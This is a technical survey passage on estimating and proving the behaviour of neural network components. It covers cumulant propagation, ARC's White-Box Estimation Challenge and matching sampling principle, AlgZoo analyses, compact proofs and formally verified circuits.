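The experiments on rare outputs in the previous section did not show whether such methods work for a component's activation. Wu and colleagues tested a similar case by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's mean output is therefore the probability that the sum exceeds 3.

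The experiment used 205 random seeds and gave the third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, the third-order method had a relative error of under 30%. It beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

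The method can do this because it infers the tail of the distribution from the cumulants it has tracked, so it never needs to find an input that exceeds the threshold. This works if low-order cumulants determine most of the tail, as they apparently do in these random networks. The estimate could be very inaccurate for a neuron whose rare activations come from a specific combination of conditions that those cumulants don't capture.

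### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the mean activation of every neuron in every layer under Gaussian inputs. The programs therefore estimate the behaviour of individual components, although AIcrowd ranks entries only on the final layer.

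The score for each network is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.5. A program that exceeds the budget receives the score for guessing zero everywhere. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. Final rankings depend on a private set of networks, so tuning a program to the public ones does not help.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announces a round with networks four times deeper than those in the warm-up round. The next round changed the networks' shape again.

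| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In each round, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. If the conjecture about (L/n)^K is right, Phase 1 was very unfavourable to cumulant propagation. Phase 2 has the same depth-to-width ratio as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues did well.

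*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (AIcrowd, 2026) reports that variations on sampling tended to do best in Phase 1. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. In early October 2026, AIcrowd was still re-running Phase 1 entries on private networks and had not announced official results. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October.

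Contestants have reported more details, which the organisers have not confirmed. Several used a fixed set of inputs spread evenly in all directions instead of random ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the 50 public networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another contestant's survey of methods, describes an improved form of cumulant propagation that cut the third-order method's error by 77% at layer 32. The improved method's error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

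The survey describes a contestant who ran 1,024 inputs through each network and saved computation by dropping neurons that were active on only a few of them. Raising the cut-off from one activation to eight hardly affected the estimates, but at 16 the squared error doubled, and at 64 it was more than 50 times as high. Neurons that look nearly inactive in a small sample can therefore have a large combined effect on later layers.

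The survey, which jamesrahenry compiled with help from a language model, covers only methods that contestants chose to publish. Its original version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found that 864 submissions scored better than their own and that almost none of these had a public description.

Some contestants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that weights a form of covariance propagation at 0.75 and sampling at 0.25, with an error about 25% below its baseline. Mixing the two methods helps when their errors differ.

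Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The Phase 1 entries don't support this prediction for deep, fairly narrow networks, but they don't refute it either, because the best method contestants found in one summer may be far from the best possible.

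### The matching sampling principle

ARC's expectation comes from its more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle is that for any quantity that sampling can estimate about a network, some mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

The precise statement is in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network receives a context c and a random input x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

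- G takes no more time than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The squared error of G, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output. This is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- G is mechanistic.

Without the context, there would be only one average to estimate, and the explanation could simply state it. A short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them. The explanation need not be readable by people, and may be as large and complicated as the network.

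ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and 100 tested inputs all produce 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the tests give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

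The rule also applies to components. If two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method may not assume that they are correlated in general (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). Winer also rejects checking for deception one neuron at a time, since deception would depend on how neurons interact.

### Why structure might replace samples

Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a logical circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must come from the circuit's structure, and describes two possible causes.

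Different parts of the circuit might use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. An explanation could describe these correlations, and the estimator could use them to correct its answer without running the circuit. Or the output might depend on only ten of the bits and be 1 for 49% of their combinations. The explanation would identify the ten bits, and the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations, which is far fewer than 10,000.

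Structure can help much more with rare events. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can deduce from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes a few million samples, but observing the catastrophic output directly takes about 10¹⁸. Quadratic logit decomposition also multiplies probabilities, but it assumes independence instead of deducing it from the structure.

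The argument depends on every such gap having an explanation short enough to write down, which the examples don't establish. The principle is also hard to test while "mechanistic" has no exact meaning, because ARC could attribute a failure to a poor explanation or a poor estimator. Wu and colleagues call the broader conjecture bold. It would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

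There is some support from simpler random problems. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling for problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. They are further behind for one problem, the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. (A permanent is like a determinant in which every term has a plus sign.)

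ARC also hoped to replace the vague third condition with a formal one. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite cumulative squared error. Such an estimator would be strictly better than sampling by this measure, because the squared error of sampling falls as 1/N and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

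An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified with the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture is therefore very likely false, but Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only equal performance. They regard the counterexample as a small piece of evidence against ARC's wider programme. Its main consequence is that there is still no formal test of whether an estimator is mechanistic. Finite cumulative error would have been an imperfect test anyway, because methods that use evenly spread inputs often achieve it without being mechanistic.

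### Objections to the programme

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi explains that he worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a theoretical researcher for a little over a year and became sceptical of its programme. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Winer points out that the posts predate much of the current programme.

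It is difficult to decide what an explanation should cover. A trained network's behaviour depends partly on its computations and partly on facts absorbed from its data. Nobody can deduce from a network's structure that a certain river flows through a certain city. A commenter on Matolcsi's first post on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* suggests that explaining purely computational systems is a separate and cleaner problem. According to a reply, ARC doesn't plan to draw a clear line between computation and absorbed facts. Instead, an algorithm with a limited computing budget would build the explanation piece by piece, guided by a measure of each piece's importance.

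The choice of measure is therefore critical. If the measure is the average loss, a rare dangerous behaviour may affect it so little that the explanation leaves the behaviour out, and the estimator would then miss the event it was meant to detect.

The explanation also has to be findable, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which an algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using compute proportional to that used for training. The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. ARC considers this acceptable because, under the principle, estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. But a developer estimating the behaviour of one particular network would have to rely on that average.

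### From random to trained networks

The largest gap is between random and trained weights. In a wide random network, the high-order cumulants have little influence on the average output, so a method can leave them out, but training may create the combinations that make them important.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a neuron receives three signals, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and computes ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 2). It outputs 1 when all three signals are +1 and 0 otherwise. The signals s₁ and s₂ are independent, but an earlier layer may have computed s₃ from them.

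| How s₃ arises | Probability that the neuron is active | Estimate from means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of s₁ and s₂ | 12.5% | 0.107 |
| s₃ = s₁ · s₂ | 25% | 0.107 |
| s₃ = −s₁ · s₂ | 0% | 0.107 |

The neuron's mean output equals the probability that it is active, so the true means in the three cases are 0.125, 0.25 and 0. In all three, every signal has a mean of 0 and every pair has a covariance of 0, so covariance propagation gives the same estimate each time. Only the third-order cumulant distinguishes the cases, with values of 0, 1 and −1. With 20 signals, the last of which is the product of the other 19, the difference would first appear in a cumulant of order 20. Tracking every cumulant up to that order is impossible, so the estimator would need a way to select the one that matters.

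ARC proposes supplying this information as advice that is updated with each step of training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has not yet shown how to carry out the update in general. In 2025, it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. It did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks.

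Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. ARC says it is hard to design good methods for trained networks, even tiny ones. The next section covers the AlgZoo models, which are tiny trained networks.

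Language models present further problems. Winer writes that ARC still needs to learn how to handle real-world input distributions, such as ordinary text, and how to identify structure as training adds it. A transformer's attention weights also depend on products of activations, which the published method for MLPs doesn't cover. For a neuron or an attention head in a current language model, sampling is still the practical way to estimate average behaviour.

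## Checking every input: enumeration, exact analysis and proof

Sampling and mechanistic estimates both give averages, which only weakly constrain the worst case. A full characterisation of a component has to account for every input in a stated set. If the set is small, researchers can run the network on every input. If it is large or infinite, they have to show from the weights that the network processes many inputs in the same way, so that one calculation covers all of those inputs.

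### Running every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that outputs the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one attention head, no neurons and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to run the model on all of them. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and the average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

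After a complete run, researchers have nothing left to estimate. If they also record the head's output on each sequence, the resulting table characterises the head on this set fully and without error.

Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the required runs by 64. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run every possible sequence only up to a length of four. Sequences of ten numbers would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

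### Tabulating one attention head

A component may depend on only a few variables even when the network accepts far too many inputs to enumerate. Head 1.5 (L1H5) of GPT-2 Small seems to be such a component. It attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "Monday" to "Tuesday", but not to other copies of the same word. If the text contains no other words from the category, it attends to the marker at the start of the text.

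Researchers who studied the head began by finding out which earlier parts of the model it depends on. They used mean ablation on the vectors that represent each token, the vectors that represent each position, the first attention layer and the first layer of neurons. Only the token vectors and the first layer of neurons mattered. The head's input at each position is therefore roughly a fixed vector e(t) for each token t, whatever the rest of the text says. When the head attends from token s to token t, the raw score is

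score(s, t) = e(s) · M · e(t),

where M is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of scores has about 2.5 billion entries, which a computer can calculate. For "red", the ten highest scores all belong to other colours, such as versions of "green", "blue" and "yellow". "Red" and "RED" are not among them.

The researchers also explained why the head avoids repeated words. Nearly all of its behaviour comes from the symmetric part of M, for which the score is a sum over fixed directions pᵢ:

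score(s, t) = Σ λᵢ · (pᵢ · e(s)) · (pᵢ · e(t)).

When s and t are the same token, each term is a square multiplied by λᵢ, so every negative λᵢ lowers the score from a token to itself. Suppose there are two directions, with λ = 1 and λ = −1, and "red" has coordinates (2, 1) and "blue" has (2, −1). The score from "red" to "blue" is 4 + 1 = 5, but the score from "red" to itself is 4 − 1 = 3. Of the head's 64 values of λ, 33 are negative. When the researchers set these to zero, the scores from tokens to themselves rose and the categories remained.

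The table leaves out several things:

- It contains scores, not attention weights. A weight also depends on which other tokens are in the text, though anyone with the table can calculate it for a given text.
- It assumes that word order and the first attention layer don't matter. The researchers tested this on a prompt of shuffled words from hand-picked categories. In ordinary sentences, the first attention layer may add information that changes where the head attends, and nobody has put a bound on the resulting error.
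- It describes where the head attends, but not what it copies or whether the copied information affects the model's output. McDougall and colleagues' calculation for head 10.7, which found the tokens that the head would suppress for each token it might attend to, is closer to this missing half.

The table is a prediction about all text that a researcher can test, but it falls short of a full characterisation.

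### A network with ten parameters

Real-valued inputs cannot all be listed in a table, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, called a linear region, the same neurons stay active and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. Finding all the regions gives an exact formula for the output on every input.

ARC's *AlgZoo* does this for a ten-parameter network called M(2,2). It is one of the trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that ARC published as test cases for full understanding. M(2,2) reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to identify the second-largest, meaning the smaller. It has two neurons, and each neuron's value after the first number feeds into both neurons' values after the second.

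ARC first rescales the neurons in a way that doesn't change the network's answers. After the first number, neuron 1 holds ReLU(x₀) and neuron 2 holds ReLU(−x₀). After the second number they hold

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − p · ReLU(x₀) + q · ReLU(−x₀)),

neuron 2 = ReLU(−x₁ + r · ReLU(x₀) − s · ReLU(−x₀)).

The weights p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the logit for "x₁ is smaller" minus the logit for "x₀ is smaller". It has the form

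Δ = v · neuron 2 − u · neuron 1,

where u and v are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₁ < x₀ and negative when x₁ > x₀. Working through the cases gives six linear regions:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above r·x₀ | 1 | −u(x₁ − p·x₀) | Always right |
| Positive | Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | 1 and 2 | (up + vr)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ | Wrong only if x₁ is very close to x₀ |
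| Positive | Below p·x₀ | 2 | v(r·x₀ − x₁) | Always right |
| Negative | Above s·x₀ | 1 | −u(x₁ − q·x₀) | Always right |
| Negative | Between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | 1 and 2 | (uq + vs)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ | Wrong only if x₁ is very close to x₀ |
| Negative | Below q·x₀ | 2 | v(s·x₀ − x₁) | Always right |

In the top row, for example, x₁ is greater than r·x₀ and r is at least 1, so x₁ is the larger number. It is also greater than p·x₀, so Δ is correctly negative.

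All the errors occur where both neurons are active. There, the network switches its answer at the line where Δ = 0, when it should switch at x₁ = x₀. ARC found that the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ in these two regions are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. A line with a slope of 1 + 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian with the line x₁ = x₀. The network is wrong in the thin wedge between them, and there is one such wedge for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀. Independent Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

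2 × (1/4,096) / (2π) ≈ 1/12,900.

This is close to the measured rate of about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

The table also fully characterises both neurons, because it gives their state in every region and the formulas above it give their exact values. For instance, zero-ablating neuron 2 changes nothing in the two regions where only neuron 1 is active. The analysis shows that setting p, q, r and s all to exactly 1 would improve the network by removing the wedges. ARC built such a network by hand, and it has 100% accuracy.

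### Surprise accounting

ARC has a test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation like this amounts to full understanding. The test adds up two amounts, both measured in bits:

- The surprise of the explanation comes from the results of the checks that it relies on. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs 1 bit, and a result with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ costs k bits.
- The remaining surprise is how unexpected the network's actual accuracy still is to someone who has the explanation.

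The explanation counts as full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network, which is a rough measure of how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

For M(2,2), ARC counts 10 bits for the signs of the parameters and 4 for whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1. It counts another 4 for comparing the two coefficients in each region with one active neuron, though these may be avoidable because the comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each. The remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact, so the total is about 40 bits.

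Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training supplied. ARC considers 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC's conclusion that it fully understands the network therefore depends partly on judgement.

A complete table of outputs fully characterises a model's behaviour but can explain almost nothing by this test. For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, a random guess among 64 numbers has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. Each correct answer therefore adds 6 bits, and 16.8 million correct answers add up to about 100 million bits. The whole network takes up only about 266,000 bits at 32 bits per weight, and training can't have supplied more bits of optimisation than that.

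Surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of one quantity, usually accuracy, so an explanation could pass while ignoring anything a component does that doesn't affect that quantity.

### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Listing linear regions soon becomes impractical. Each neuron is either active or inactive after each number, so M(2,2) has at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns of activity, only six of which occur in regions of nonzero size. The next network ARC analysed, M(4,3), has four neurons and reads three numbers, so the limit is 2¹² = 4,096. For M(16,10) it is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these patterns can't occur, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth. Checking them one by one would then take far more bits than the weights contain, and far more computation than sampling.

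M(4,3) has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC found approximate symmetries between its regions, so one calculation can stand for several, which reduces the computation and the surprise. The resulting accuracy estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than for M(2,2). The analysis again led to a better network, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

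M(16,10) has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with an accuracy of 95.3%. Here ARC looked for neurons with simple roles. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and after each new number x they update roughly as follows:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4),

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Suppose the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, and neurons 2 and 4 both start at 0. After the 3, they hold 0 and 3. After the 1, they hold 3 and 0, and after the 5, they hold 3 and 2. Neuron 2 always holds the largest number before the latest one (or 0 if none is positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value.

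Three more neurons use these values. Neuron 7 approximately computes the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. This "leave-one-out maximum" helps with this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

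The trained network is still unexplained. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five simple neurons are approximate, and nobody has bounded their errors, which are larger for the more complex neurons. Without bounds, the descriptions don't yield a good estimate of accuracy. ARC says that even a mechanistic estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgoZoo networks, including this one.

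### Proofs that skip most of the inputs

A lower bound on accuracy is enough for many purposes, and it can take much less computation than an exact answer. Gross and colleagues proved such bounds for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. Each proof first shows that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, then applies that calculation to the trained weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

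The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the model works. Its head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. On average, each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the head gives about 53% of its attention to the 50, because 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) ≈ 0.53.

One proof reduces the sequences to simpler ones with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (because the head attends from the last position) and one other. Gross and colleagues show that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that uses only that sequence's numbers and keeps its largest and last. This works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, so they call this proof cubic.

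Even shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about whatever they leave out, so their bounds can be very pessimistic. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is f + g, where f is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, and g is 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The true margin is always 10, but adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives a bound of 0, because it combines f from case B with g from case A. One of the paper's techniques avoids most of this underestimation by moving the average of g in each case into f before taking the minimum. The new f is then 10 in both cases, the remainder of g is 0, and the bound is 10.

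| Proof | Operations | Proven lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified path around the head and the crudest error bound | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

The bounds are averages over the 151 models. The cubic proof takes about two operations per possible sequence and fails to certify about 4.7% of the sequences. The model is wrong on only 0.08%, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the proof being loose. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would estimate the accuracy with a typical error of 0.03 percentage points, far closer to the truth than the cubic bound, but only the proof guarantees a minimum accuracy.

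The bounds also indicate how well the researchers understand the model. In some of the sub-cubic proofs, they replaced the table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. The bounds were tighter for models whose attention was closer to this pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

### Why small errors add up

The simplified parts of a proof always leave some error, and the proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors. Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. When the result passes through several matrices, these worst-case allowances multiply.

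Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the product gave a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial. Multiplying out the matrices in full would avoid this, but it would also remove much of the saving in computation.

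Measuring the actual error of the product shows that the individual errors mostly do not line up. A short proof would need a reason for this, and the only reason may be that the errors look like noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case, which is also the aim of ARC's mechanistic estimates.

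Later researchers have extended compact proofs to transformers trained on modular addition and, more generally, on group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) summarises these results, which include useful bounds on harder tasks and tighter bounds from more detailed explanations. According to the paper, the main obstacle to extending the method to larger models is having to write each proof by hand. It therefore tries to base proofs on a crosscoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns features from several layers at once. It leaves a better understanding of the copying half of an attention head, and the formal proof for it, to future work.

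In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising because they reward several qualities of a good explanation together. A proof has to be accurate to give a tight bound and simple to be short. So far, researchers have shown this only for small models with precisely defined tasks. For ordinary text, they would also need a formal definition of the right answer.

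### Circuits with a proven error bound

The proofs above cover every input to a small model. Another approach works with somewhat larger networks but covers only small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses it to find circuits in image models that provably match the full network within those neighbourhoods.

Let G be the full network and C a circuit. They define two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

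- C is *input-robust* if, with everything outside it fixed at chosen values such as zero, its output differs from G's by at most δ for every image within a distance ε of the chosen images.
- C is *patching-robust* if its output on each chosen image stays within δ of G's when the parts outside C take the values that they would have on any image in a stated neighbourhood.

Two images are within ε of each other if no pixel value differs by more than ε. Input-robustness covers changes to the image, while patching-robustness covers changes to the replacement values used in ablation.

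Existing verification programs answer questions about one network. Given a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, they try to prove that no input in the range produces that output. To compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into a doubled network:

1. They make a second copy of the network and fix everything outside the circuit in that copy.
2. They feed the same image to both copies.
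3. They ask the verifier to prove that the two copies' outputs never differ by more than δ anywhere in the neighbourhood.

For patching-robustness, one copy runs the circuit on the chosen image, and the other runs the full network on an image that can vary within the neighbourhood. Extra connections carry the full network's activations into the parts of the first copy outside the circuit. A version with three copies tests both properties at once.

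To find a circuit, the researchers started with the whole network and tried removing one neuron or image filter at a time. They made a removal permanent only if the verifier could prove that the property still held. As a baseline, they ran the same search but compared outputs only on the chosen images. Most experiments used about 100 circuits per dataset, each based on three images from the same class.

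| Dataset | Parts in the network | ε | δ | Size of baseline circuit | Baseline circuits that were robust | Size of verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
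| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the verified circuits were robust, as the search guarantees. The baseline took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. Changes this small are almost invisible, so a circuit can match the network on the images a researcher tested but differ from it on images that look the same.

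The results for patching were similar. On MNIST, 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation were robust. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 46% and 33%, excluding the 31% of checks on which the verifier ran out of time. The verified CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

The guarantees cover very few images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the neighbourhoods of three MNIST images make up less than one part in 10¹³⁰⁰ of all possible images. When Hadad and colleagues widened the neighbourhoods on MNIST by raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 out of 34, and none of the baseline circuits was robust. So a small circuit may be an accurate description only because the set of inputs is small.

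The guarantee also depends on which outputs are compared. In the three image-classification tasks, the main experiments compare only the logit of the correct class. A circuit could stay within δ on that logit and still choose a different class because another logit had changed. The researchers also tried a criterion based on the margin between the top two classes. On MNIST, 73% of baseline circuits met this criterion, but the verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the baseline circuits.

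A search that removes parts one at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit, such as two that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that property if the patching neighbourhood contains the input neighbourhood, and if any mixture of activations from different images in the patching neighbourhood could also arise from a single image. Real networks may not meet the second condition.

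### What the hardness results rule out

Hadad and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear property is NP-hard, because a network can represent a logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes "x or y", and 1 − x computes "not x". Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 on such inputs is then the same problem as deciding whether the formula has a solution. No known method solves this problem for every formula in time polynomial in the formula's length, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

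Counting linear regions is also hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that, even with one hidden layer, it is NP-hard and #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula). With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is hard. A single layer of 100 neurons with ten inputs can have up to about 19 trillion regions.

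If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, these results rule out a fast method that gives an exact answer for every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. M(2,2) has six regions, and anyone can list them. They also leave room for methods that accept less than an exact answer:

- A verifier can sometimes answer "unknown", as the one that Hadad and colleagues used did when it ran out of time.
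- A proof can give a loose bound. The cubic proof's cost grows with the square of the sequence length, while the cost of running every sequence grows exponentially.
- A sample can estimate an average. About 2,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any probability with a typical error of at most 0.01, however complicated the network is.

A proof also does not require counting regions. In the largest-of-four transformer, the argument about weighted averages covers whole families of sequences without counting the regions they fall into.

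Restricting the set of inputs can remove the difficulty too. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study explanations that list the input features responsible for a network's predictions. Finding a list from which no features can be removed is NP-hard for a single prediction. But they show that a version averaged over a fixed dataset takes polynomial time, even for neural networks. Adding features to the list never makes the average worse, so a method can safely discard unnecessary features one at a time. The resulting guarantee may not hold for inputs outside that dataset.

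## Why complete knowledge of behaviour may not identify the mechanism

A complete table of a network's outputs does not show how the network computes them, because two networks can give the same output on every possible input and still use different intermediate steps. Testing more inputs can reduce the separate problem of a limited dataset, but it cannot distinguish two networks whose outputs always agree.

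Take the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Here are two ways to build it:

- Circuit 1 computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both results are 1.
- Circuit 2 computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either result is 1.

| A | B | Circuit 1: A or B | Circuit 1: not both | Circuit 2: A but not B | Circuit 2: B but not A | Output of either circuit |
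|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who could see the intermediate values could easily tell the circuits apart. Ablation would also work. Setting "A or B" to 0 makes circuit 1 output 0 on every input, while setting "A but not B" to 0 leaves circuit 2 correct on three of the four inputs.

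Even a record of every component's output on every input may not determine what each component computes. In circuit 1, "A or B" and "not both" are never 0 at the same time, so the record would be the same whether the final gate is an AND gate or a gate that checks whether its two inputs are equal. A researcher could tell the two gates apart only by forcing both intermediate values to 0.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

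### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained small networks to compute a logic gate, such as AND or XOR. Each network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so they could search through possible explanations almost exhaustively.

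One search first looked for circuits by deleting neurons and connections in every combination that removed more than 30% of the network, and keeping each remaining circuit that still computed the gate perfectly. The researchers then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off that turned its activations into zeros and ones. They counted each consistent assignment of gates to neurons as one interpretation.

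The choice of cut-off can change what a neuron computes. In one network, a neuron was most active when both inputs were 0 and least active when both were 1. With a cut-off of −0.003 it computed "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.321 it computed "neither".

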